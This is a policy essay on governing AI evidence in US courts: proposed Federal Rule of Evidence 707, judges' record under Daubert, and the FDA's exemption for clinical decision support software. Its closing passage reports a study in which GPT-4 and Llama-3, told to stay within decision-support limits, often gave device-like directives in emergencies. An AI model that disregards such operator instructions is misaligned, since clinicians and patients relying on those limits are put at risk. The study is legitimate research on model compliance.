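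Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its probative value (how far it helps settle a disputed fact). But several appeals courts have held that a judge must assume the evidence is true when measuring its probative value. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), a trial judge excluded a birth certificate as untrustworthy, and the appeals court called this a "legal error". This assumption has a perverse result for AI evidence, because a facial recognition match would, if true, go a long way towards proving who committed the crime, so Rule 403 favours admitting it however often the software is wrong.

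Capra explains that the federal rules require only two kinds of evidence to be reliable, hearsay and expert testimony, and that AI output offered without an expert is neither.

### What proposed Rule 707 would require

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, first suggested a rule to close the gap, and the committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. The draft applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a human witness. The court could admit the output only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. After public comment, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. Furman gives the new text in full.

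| | 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output that would be expert testimony from a human | The product of "artificial intelligence" that would be expert testimony from a human |
| What the proponent must show | Rule 702's four conditions, by cross-reference | The same four conditions, written out |
| Need for an expert | None in the text, though the note predicts difficulty without one | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
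| Warning the other side | Mentioned only in the note | Reasonable notice, required by the text |
| Exempt | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, of which a court may take judicial notice |

The committee considered three versions of the redraft. The first always required an expert to show the judge that the system was reliable. The third also required an expert at trial, which would have made the new rule almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred the second version, in the table, because it allows that convincing validation studies could one day be enough by themselves. Roth read this version's requirement to "provide" an expert as leaving room for a written statement instead of a live witness, which litigants already use in some *Daubert* hearings.

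The explanatory note from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether the system's training data represents the people involved in the case. A facial recognition program trained mostly on white faces might be accurate on average but unreliable for a Black defendant. Training data can also mislead in less obvious ways. The committee cites an article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito about a program that seemed to recognise horses but had learned to spot a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures.

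The judge would also ask whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. The hospital's model might misread the shorthand in the local notes, so a study from a hospital where doctors write in full sentences would be weak evidence that its advice is reliable here. The idea of intended use reflects the same concern. The note leaves the judge to decide how similar the circumstances must be.

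Other questions concern access, the lack of which defeated the sub-postmasters. The judge would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside researchers can obtain it, for example through research licences. The judge would also look at what records the system keeps and whether someone could reproduce the output. The opponent should receive roughly the information about how the system works that a human expert would have to disclose.

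A developer might answer that the details are trade secrets. The redraft does not settle that dispute, which the committee regards as a matter for the rules on civil and criminal procedure. Capra quotes a solution from Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a specialist in law and computing. They would usually let the opponent examine the system under a court order that protects the secrets. In their view, a party that wants to use AI evidence can't refuse the other side any chance to evaluate it.

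The note is strictest about processes that nobody can explain. In most such cases, the judge should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how the system was developed and by producing evidence of a low error rate, such as validation studies. The earlier note allowed the same rebuttal but didn't mention an expert here. Even their developers can't fully trace how frontier models reach an answer, so under this passage a judge would by default find that most of their expert-like output had not been shown to be reliable. Whether a court needs an explanation when the test results are good is disputed.

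Admitting the output would still leave a problem, because the jury may never see the expert who satisfied the judge. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tentatively agreed at its November 2025 meeting to draw attention to this difference between machines and human experts, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The note suggests that judges warn jurors that such evidence is subject to error. Under the earlier wording, jurors should not assume output to be "reliable — or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The redraft drops "or unreliable", so the suggested warning now cautions only against assuming that the output is reliable.

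### The objections and the replies

Of 59 public comments on the 2025 draft, three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Capra responds to the main complaints in a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

The US Department of Justice thought the rule was premature because it saw no demonstrated need, only "a handful of anecdotal cases and theoretical academic papers". The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also wanted to wait and see what problems arose. Capra counted 12 commenters who thought it was too early for a rule and 24 who thought one was necessary now. He replied that criminal lawyers have encountered AI evidence offered without an expert, even if some civil lawyers never have. He added that a revised draft published in 2026 could not take effect until December 2028. By then, he expected courts to be dealing with AI summaries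 of bulky evidence, AI-enhanced video and AI-assisted forensic conclusions.

There is less relevant case law than this reply suggests. *Gafford* was about a tracking tag, and *Gatlin* was a suit for damages. But the shortage of rulings is only a weak sign that machine evidence isn't being used. Judges mostly write opinions on evidence when a lawyer objects, and lawyers have little basis to object if no rule requires the evidence to be reliable. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the May meeting that defenders already see this kind of evidence in their cases, according to the minutes attached to Furman.

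The Justice Department also considered the rule redundant. Besides Rules 901 and 403, it pointed to Rule 611(a), which gives judges control over the order of witnesses and the way lawyers present evidence. Capra had surveyed the reported uses of that power and found 25 kinds, from letting jurors ask questions to realigning the parties, but none involved excluding evidence for being unreliable.

The department's position has some support in *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from SkyECC, an encrypted phone network. Defence experts argued that someone had modified the data several times and had probably used AI to build the spreadsheets. The judge excluded the messages under Rule 901, the authenticity rule, until prosecutors could further show that they were accurate. Existing law therefore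 kept out doubtful evidence, but Capra thinks the judge arguably mistook a question of reliability for one of authenticity. A judge who read Rule 901 more literally might have admitted the messages.

Nearly all the critics, and some supporters, found "machine-generated" too broad. They worried that it would cover emails, dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and MRI scans. Capra considered most of these fears "overheated", since the rule covered only conclusions that would be expert testimony if a person gave them, and a dashcam video of a crash contains no such conclusion. He still recommended a narrower term, citing the politics of rulemaking. He also dropped the exception for simple scientific instruments, which he said had received no support in the public comments.

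The new term also has problems. Roth feared that "artificial intelligence" might leave out older software that draws conclusions, such as programs that calculate blood alcohol. The UK government's proposal has a similar gap for breathalysers. Several commenters preferred to distinguish machines that measure from machines that infer, and Owens gave an example at the May meeting. Police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of a phone, and a plain copy may not need an expert. If an AI tool then studies the copied messages to identify the suspect's main contacts, it is doing an analyst's job. This distinction fits the purpose of the rule better than any definition of AI, although a single product may well both measure and infer.

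Plaintiffs' and defence lawyers both feared that the rule would let parties introduce machine opinions without an expert, and this objection changed the draft more than any other. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, wanted a presumption that such opinions are admissible only through an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Capra called this a common misconception. He wrote that parties can already offer AI output without an expert, and that the rule would add an obstacle where there is now almost none.

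Capra is right about the law, but the lawyers may be right about how people would respond to it. Someone who would never have thought to offer a chatbot's analysis without an expert could read the 2025 text as permission to try. The rule's net effect on the amount of such evidence would then depend on how many lawyers already offer it, which nobody seems to have counted. The redraft removes most of the temptation by normally requiring an expert. But an expert could still convince the judge before the trial, and the jury could then hear the output from someone who can't answer questions about it.

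Other commenters objected to the cost. One plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the expense of proving AI evidence reliable would infringe the constitutional right to a civil jury trial. Roth expected little extra expense, because parties already fight over software in *Daubert* hearings when an expert has used it. Her reasoning is less reassuring for parties who could not afford an expert in the first place. The burden falls on whoever offers the output, and sometimes that will be a defendant offering output that implicates someone else. Roth suggested letting courts excuse late notice for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary.

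### Who supports the rule, and a stricter version

The federal defenders were among the clearest supporters of the rule. Owens argued that prosecutors increasingly introduce the output of analytical tools through officers and case agents who did not design or test the tools and can't explain them. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL), an association of experienced courtroom lawyers, endorsed the rule in a letter of February 2026. ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* justifies this support on the grounds that AI outputs often function like expert testimony, and parties should not be able to use them to bypass the safeguards for human experts. ACTL saw no need for a broader rule.

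The split partly follows who would bear the burden of proof. Prosecutors offer most of the forensic evidence in criminal trials, so their department would often bear it and defendants would benefit. This doesn't make either side's argument wrong, but it suggests caution about the department's assurance that present rules work well.

The Innocence Project, which works to free people whom courts have wrongly convicted, welcomed the effort but wanted more. In the comment summarised by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, it proposed a separate set of standards for "machine opinions". A judge would ask whether:

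- the developers used data that represents the population in the case;
- the training and validation methods suit the purpose and have undergone independent testing and peer review;
- the user applied the system in a domain where it has proved accurate;
- anything went wrong in the particular run;
- the system's record supports the particular inference that the party wants to draw.

Much of this overlaps with the committee's note, but the note only guides judges and doesn't bind them as the text of a rule would. The fourth question also goes further than a general error rate, because a system that is right 99 times in 100 can still be wrong on the run at issue. Capra resisted separate standards, arguing that the same tool would then face different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it.

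The Innocence Project would also require an expert in every case. Suppose independent researchers had tested the hospital's model on 5,000 of its own patients and published a low error rate. The redraft would let a judge accept that study as sufficient proof in exceptional circumstances, while the Innocence Project's version would still require an expert to appear and answer questions about how the model was developed and validated. The American Civil Liberties Union, which strongly favoured a rule, agreed with the Innocence Project, arguing that nobody can cross-examine a document and that the documents often come from the company selling the product. Capra replied that an absolute requirement would become outdated as ways of validating AI improve. For now, the two versions would probably give the same result in nearly every case because, according to the committee's note, the standards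 ordinarily cannot be met without an expert.

### The rule's present status

The May 2026 redraft of Rule 707 differed so much from the published version that it would need a new round of public comment. The committee decided to consult technologists and practising lawyers first. It had also been drafting Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes (fabricated recordings and documents that are hard to detect), and chose to examine both rules at a symposium. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), Rule 707 in any form was now more than three years from taking effect.

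The committee scheduled its meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*, a digest of official notices. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them useful to courts and workable for litigants. By November, the project was bogged down in concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it. The parent committee, which must approve any new draft for publication, next meets on 5 January 2027.

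Jeffrey Bellin has proposed another way to close the gap. In his abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he treats the federal proposal as having already failed and notes that the states have not agreed on a solution either. He would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. By default, a witness could then not repeat ChatGPT's conclusions about the defendant, just as they could not repeat a neighbour's. Hearsay law also has exceptions, many of them for statements made in circumstances that suggest they are trustworthy, such as routine business records. Bellin considers this framework well suited to sorting AI evidence. Judges would still have to decide which systems deserve an exception, which would require much the same evidence about data, testing and error rates as Rule 707 would have.

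## Choosing who applies the test: how well judges have done it

Rule 707 and Bellin's alternative would both leave a judge to decide whether an AI system is reliable. According to *How Experts View* (2025), only 7.35 per cent of federal judges have an undergraduate degree in science or technology. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, see a paradox in judges needing experts to explain what they don't understand while also having to screen out the experts who would mislead. Judges have screened experts under *Daubert* since 1993, which is probably the longest record of generalists applying a default-exclusion rule.

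### What judges know about error rates

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. The judges found general acceptance, the old *Frye* test, the most useful factor.

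A judge who can't explain an error rate to a researcher may still be able to assess one when two lawyers are arguing about it. But she then depends on the lawyers, and sometimes on the witness. In *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". His testimony had presumably helped to produce those convictions, so they weren't independent evidence that it was accurate. That judge saw the problem, but another might have accepted the figure.

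In a later national survey summarised by CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though by much less than lawyers did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, perhaps because training made them stricter or because strict judges sought more of it. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) quotes a researcher, Linna, who wants courts to train judges in AI as well.

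### Whether *Daubert* kept more evidence out

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked trial judges in 1991 and 1998 about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. Judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25 per cent of the earlier trials and 41 per cent of the later ones (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002, *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*). The increase was probably larger, because the survey missed cases in which the judge had excluded every expert.

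However, judges rarely cited the reasons that *Daubert* had added when they excluded testimony. In 1998 they mostly said that the testimony was irrelevant (47 per cent of exclusions), that the witness was unqualified (42 per cent) or that the testimony wouldn't help the jury (40 per cent). Only 18 per cent cited unreliable methods, and fewer than 2 per cent cited an error rate that was unknown or too high. This would be a poor approach to AI evidence, because a frontier model's answer is usually relevant and the model has no qualifications to check, so its error rate matters more than a surgeon's does.

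Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill read 399 federal trial-court opinions from 1980 to mid-1999 for RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001). UPI (2002) reported that exclusions rose after *Daubert* and later fell as parties brought better evidence. If better evidence caused the fall, that supports the earlier argument that exclusion gives a vendor a reason to test its model. But exclusions could also have fallen because judges became less strict or because lawyers began to challenge sounder experts.

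The effect is harder to find in state courts. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, measured how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. Defendants can often do this when the plaintiff is from another state, but they have less to gain from it once the state adopts *Daubert* too. Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in 1997, while neighbouring New York did not. Defendants in Connecticut moved about 0.3 per cent of injury and similar cases both before and after the switch, and the comparison with New York showed no significant change.

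Cheng and Yoon then compared 16 states from 1994 to 2000, controlling for differences between states and years. Adopting *Daubert* changed the rate by about 0.005 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error was about 0.17 points either way, more than half of Connecticut's rate, so they could have missed a real effect in a state like Connecticut.

Helland and Klick (2009), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, used a large set of state cases to test whether *Daubert* changed the kind of expert parties hired. They found very little sign that it did, even in lawsuits over defective products, where complaints about "junk science" were loudest. Their data covered the experts' observable characteristics, so the study would not have detected a change to better methods among experts with the same credentials.

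Cheng and Yoon suggest that *Daubert* made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, including judges in states that kept *Frye*. This would explain both the federal and the state results. If they are right, how carefully judges examine AI evidence may matter more than the exact wording of Rule 707.

Courts can also loosen a strict text by misreading it. According to IADC, an association of defence lawyers, the federal appeals court in New York took *Daubert* to imply a "presumption of admissibility" in the 1990s, and later rulings continued the error. Such a presumption reverses the burden of proof. In *Fact or Fiction*, Silverman (2021) complained of the same reversal in other courts. He was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform group, whose members benefit when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. But the judges' own rules committee shared enough of the concern to amend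 Rule 702 in 2023. The studies of rulings described here all predate the amendment, so they can't show whether its plainer wording has helped.

### Why criminal defendants lose

Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, counted who won disputes over expert evidence in rulings that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999.

| Courts | Criminal defendants challenging prosecution experts | Civil defendants challenging plaintiffs' experts |
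|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts | Won 6 of 67 | Won nearly two-thirds |
| Federal trial courts | Won 1 of 12, and only in part | Won nearly two-thirds |
| State courts | Won 50 of 211 | Won 40 per cent |

Only one of the six wins in the federal appeals courts was a reversal on the ground that the expertise itself was unreliable. In the federal trial courts, prosecutors won 28 of their 42 challenges to defence experts. Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, examined 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1999 and found that *Daubert* had no statistically significant effect on how often courts admitted experts.

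Risinger acknowledged limits to what his count could prove. Civil and criminal cases involve different kinds of expertise, appeals courts defer to trial judges, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. Prosecutors may also have had better experts.

For several kinds of evidence, that last explanation became hard to believe in 2016. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, reviewed methods for matching a trace to its source. It looked for studies in which researchers gave examiners samples of known origin and counted the mistakes. DNA analysis passed easily for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. Fingerprint comparison also passed, but PCAST warned that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It found only one properly designed study of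 matching bullets to guns. Bite-mark comparison, which courts had admitted since the 1970s, failed badly because examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

PCAST's testing method also suits frontier models, because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the examiner reaches an answer. But test results matter only if judges act on them, and *Up to the Courts* describes scientists and judges as still "at loggerheads" 25 years after *Daubert*.

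*The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Garrett and Fabricant, 2018) helps explain why. It examines 229 state criminal cases in which the court quoted the reliability requirement and discussed it at least briefly. The courts invariably admitted the evidence, mostly by citing earlier rulings or the expert's qualifications. Garrett and Fabricant blame judges' inaction rather than the wording of the rule.

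Relying on precedent saves effort and is reasonable if the first court examined the method properly. Otherwise, each new ruling makes an untested method look better established. The problem is worse with AI because the product changes. Suppose a judge admits a model's risk score in 2027 after a weak objection, and ten other judges follow. By the tenth ruling, the developer may have replaced the model twice, and the court would be relying on a decision about a version no longer in use.

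### Who pays to object

*Daubert* puts the burden of proof on the proponent, but in practice somebody has to object first. Nobody disputed the admissibility of experts in 46 per cent of the 1998 trials that Krafka and colleagues studied, and judges raised the issue unprompted in only 3 per cent. An objection usually takes a lawyer who understands the method, and often a rival expert. A drug company facing a thousand similar claims can pay for one good challenge and reuse it in each, while a defendant with a public defender has only one case. Most criminal defendants plead guilty before any judge looks at the evidence, and *Forensic Fail* gives the rarity of trials as a reason for judges to be stricter.

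This may account for much of the pattern in Risinger's table. Edmond, a legal scholar who wrote for a public inquiry in Ontario, argued that the state should have to show that its techniques are reliable, instead of leaving each defendant to challenge them. His argument is even stronger for AI outputs used outside court. A benefits claimant often has no lawyer, and an asylum seeker may not know that a model summarised her case, so a rule that excluded outputs only when someone objected would rarely exclude any.

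### What federal judges reported in 2026

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges about AI evidence, and 931 of them (45 per cent) replied. The survey, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published with its May papers, was about deepfakes. It did not measure how often parties offer an AI system's conclusions, so it is little help in judging whether Rule 707 is needed.

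Only 15 judges had encountered a claim that a recording or photograph was a deepfake, and ten of those had encountered just one. That could mean deepfakes are rare in court or that they go unnoticed. One judge pointed to a case in which an innocent person was indicted because an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence. Prosecutors later dropped the charge without explanation. The details came out only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice, and the docket of the dropped case contains no ruling on whether the evidence was genuine.

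Of the judges who had never met such a challenge, 82 per cent would want the challenger to offer some support for it before they looked further. Most who said what they would require would accept modest evidence, such as a sworn statement, or a good reason for suspicion. Only 3 per cent would insist on an expert, so objections would stay affordable. Asking the challenger for support first makes sense for recordings, because most recordings are genuine. There is no similar reason to presume that a model is accurate at a task nobody has tested it on.

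### Alternatives to a lone generalist

A weak gatekeeper can be worse than none. Take the hospital again, with a 70 per cent chance of an accurate model (500 errors a year), a 30 per cent chance of a poor one (2,500), and doctors who make 1,000 errors alone. Suppose a gatekeeper approves every accurate model but also nine out of ten poor ones. The expected number of errors is then

0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 2,500 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 350 + 705 = 1,055

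The hospital would do better to refuse every model than to rely on this gatekeeper. Her approval is useful only if she stops more than about 22 per cent of the poor models. That threshold is low, but a gatekeeper who approves whatever the previous gatekeeper approved could fail to reach it.

**Court-appointed experts.** Federal judges can already appoint their own experts. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a judge appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link between the implants and the diseases that many plaintiffs blamed on them. A neutral expert helps most when one side can't afford its own. But the panel took about two years, which is reasonable for thousands of claims but far too long for a single one. A court-appointed expert may also carry too much weight with jurors, even if she holds a minority view in her field.

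Gross asked in the 1990s whether administrative bodies should settle scientific questions instead of judges or juries. A specialist regulator can employ statisticians, demand data before anyone uses a product, and decide once for everybody, as the FDA did with the Alzheimer's blood test. Its scrutiny can begin before anyone is harmed or finds a lawyer. Judges had admitted bite-mark comparisons case by case for decades when, in 2016, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that courts stop doing so until researchers had validated the method. But a regulator that wrongly clears a model can put the same fault into every hospital, whereas a judge who wrongly admits one affects a single trial at first. Regulators may also grow close to the companies they deal with regularly.

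**Accredited outside testers.** *Forensic Fail* urges crime laboratories to run blind proficiency tests, in which managers slip samples with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work. A tester could check the hospital's model in much the same way, using past patients' records. Even a judge with no scientific training could compare the resulting error rate with the doctors' rate. Hospitals with similar patients could split the cost, so that if 40 of them shared a $400,000 test, each would pay $10,000. But a vendor who chooses and pays the tester will look for a lenient one. Accreditation shows that a tester follows proper procedures, but its test cases may still not resemble a given hospital's patients.

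**Deference to a scientific community.** Edward Cheng, who co-wrote the study of *Frye* and *Daubert*, has since proposed a "consensus rule", under which courts would ask what the relevant experts believe instead of whether a scientific claim is right. *Admitting Doubt* (2010) says *Frye* "essentially outsources" admissibility to the experts, and Cheng would have jurors defer to them as well. On the blog Schachtman Law, a practising lawyer objects that Cheng merely asserts that judges without expertise can't evaluate an expert's opinion. The survey by Gatowski and colleagues gives Cheng's assertion some support. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* proposes a milder version, in which the judge still decides but looks to the wider scientific community for guidance.

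Critics call this approach nose counting, because the number of people who hold a belief doesn't show what evidence supports it. Like *Frye*, the consensus rule would also be slow to admit a new use of a frontier model, and its result would depend on which specialists the court consults. For example, bite-mark examiners accepted bite-mark analysis, but the scientists on PCAST did not.

These jobs can be divided between an outside tester and a judge or hospital committee. For the hospital's model, the tester could measure the error rate using a method that a regulator sets. The vendor would pay the fee into a common fund so that it couldn't pick its tester. The judge or committee would then decide whether the tested patients and task were close enough to the ones at hand. Generalists are better placed to decide that than to audit a study's statistics, though they would still need enough training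 to notice when a good study is about the wrong patients.

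## Exempting advice that a clinician can check

The FDA, a specialist agency, regulates medical products in the United States. Congress has exempted some software from its oversight, on the theory that a clinician who can check a piece of advice doesn't need a regulator to vouch for the system that produced it. If that theory is right, a default-exclusion rule could also exempt a lot of software and cover only the advice that nobody can check.

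### What counts as a medical device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. The definition covers products, including software, that are intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker generally needs the FDA's permission before selling a device, although many low-risk devices are exempt. The usual route is clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Riskier devices need approval, which requires stronger evidence.

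The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took five kinds of software out of the definition of a medical device. An FDA report summarises four of them as administrative software, healthy-lifestyle apps, electronic patient records, and programs that transfer, store or display data. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is clinical decision support that meets four criteria.

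### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria. The examples below come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the law. The guidance is not binding on the FDA or anyone else. Several of the failing examples fail more than one criterion.

| Criterion | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device | Uses a radiologist's written report to list follow-up options for low bone density | Analyses a picture of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant |
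| 2. It works from medical information of a kind that clinicians accept | Uses a blood glucose result from a laboratory | Bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient to take |
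| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's record matches the practice guideline | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without disclosing what it took from the patient's record |

The first criterion has little to do with how easily someone can check the output. Software that reads a retinal photograph is still a device, even though an eye specialist can look at the same photograph. The distinction can also be subtle. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it stays under FDA oversight.

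Under the third criterion, software for patients or their carers is always a device, however good its explanations are. Exempt software for professionals may, in the FDA's words, "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but it must not replace or direct the professional's judgement.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The reason for the exemption appears in the fourth criterion, which requires that the software be intended to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. The FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and anything missing or unusual in the particular patient's data.

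The kidney software in the table does this well. It names the guideline it applies, shows which facts about the patient match which parts of the guideline, and flags missing data. A doctor with ten minutes could open the guideline and check each step against it.

The mammogram software doesn't qualify for the exemption because the doctors can't tell which information it used, whether the developer tested it on different cases from those it learned from, or which variables drove the recommendation. This is true even though the decision isn't urgent and the doctors have the training to assess the studies. The software looks more impressive at first because its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported how it performed against later findings of cancer, but those facts don't fill the gaps.

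Congress has in effect accepted verification of each output in place of validation of the system. This makes sense when checking is easy. A program that warns about a drug allergy is useful and cheap, a pharmacist can confirm the warning in a minute, and a full regulatory review might cost more than the program is worth.

But a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation cannot always verify it. She can verify the kidney software's advice by checking that the guideline recommends the treatment and that the patient fits the description. The mammogram software uses a statistical model, and even if its developer disclosed everything the FDA asks for, a doctor could not work out from the disclosures whether a particular patient needs another scan. She would be relying on validation, meaning the developer's evidence that the system is usually right, but no regulator would have examined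 that evidence and each doctor would have to assess it herself. Most of the judges whom Gatowski and colleagues surveyed had trouble with that kind of task, and although doctors learn more statistics than judges do, they have less time per decision.

The criterion also depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to check the advice, not on whether they do check it. A developer doesn't have to show that doctors read the explanations or catch mistakes, though the FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanations. A hospital that adopts an exempt product therefore can't assume that anyone has measured how often the software is wrong or how often doctors correct it.

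Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing healthcare providers objected to carrying this kind of responsibility. They were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but a single hospital sees only its own patients and usually can't inspect the model. Their objection therefore has some merit for devices and more for exempt software, which no regulator has reviewed.

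### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued an earlier version of the guidance in 2022. It published a new version on 6 January 2026, then reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 guidance clearly classified software as a device if it gave the user one specific answer "rather than a list of options". That language is gone. The FDA still says that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency will now use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the law against that software. The software is still legally a device, so a future FDA could reverse the policy without asking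 Congress.

One example in the new guidance is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that predicts the risk of a future heart attack or similar event from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure.

The case for the change is that the old rule encouraged pointless design. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) describes the criticism that developers had to build artificial choice into their products even where clinical guidelines clearly pointed to one option. Listing a second-best drug does not help a doctor check the recommended one. The old rule was also open to legal challenge. Cooley's *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) noted that the 2022 guidance contained limits that the statute does not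 spell out. Covington and Cooley are law firms that advise companies the FDA regulates, but the point about artificial choice is still a good one.

The exemption is weak because the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should assess what is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists this as an open question. If a tool applies a published guideline, anyone can look up whether the guideline allows alternatives. This is harder to check for a diagnosis. The guidance lets a tool present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but whether they are improbable is often what the doctor wants to know. If the tool wrongly dismisses a blood clot in the lung and shows only pneumonia, nothing reminds the doctor to consider a clot. Somebody would have to measure how often the tool makes this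 kind of mistake, but the exemption was supposed to make that validation unnecessary.

The FDA did not seek public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) called unusual for changes of this size in their FDA Law Blog post. They quote its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, as saying that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods that a developer might have to describe, although Gonzalez and Newberger write that it doesn't specifically mention AI. It does not address generative models separately.

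The FDA also moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that automation bias gets worse in an emergency because the user has no time to consider other information. A doctor may then follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The move matters because the new enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth, so it remains regulated even when only one answer is appropriate. The heart-risk calculator, for example, stays under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre also stays under oversight.

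This part of the guidance fits the logic of the exemption well. The invented hospital's model reads text, so it might meet the first two criteria. But its advice is often urgent, it can't show the doctors how it reached its answer, and they follow it every time. A vendor that sold it for this purpose would therefore almost certainly be selling a device and would need the FDA's permission.

### A general-purpose model that makes no medical claim

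If no vendor is involved and the hospital's doctors paste their notes into a general-purpose chatbot, the four criteria don't apply. They are exceptions to the definition of a device, which covers only products intended for medical use. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) explains that most large language models come with disclaimers against using them for medical advice, and that the FDA therefore doesn't regulate them.

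If the criteria did apply, a chatbot would do badly on them. Users can upload X-rays to it, its training data includes many sources no clinician would accept, and both patients and doctors use it. It can explain its advice at length, but the same model generates the explanation, which may not reflect how it arrived at the advice.

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep such models within the exemption. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were decision support tools without FDA authorisation and must support a professional's judgement without directing it. They also warned the models against giving directives in urgent cases. They then gave each model a routine question about preventive care, a question about an emergency, and a plea from a supposed intern who didn't know what to do. They used five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid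 overdose) and repeated each set of questions five times. In a second round they added 48 examples copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

Both models' final answers on preventive care all stayed within the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, both models often gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, which the researchers counted as device-like.

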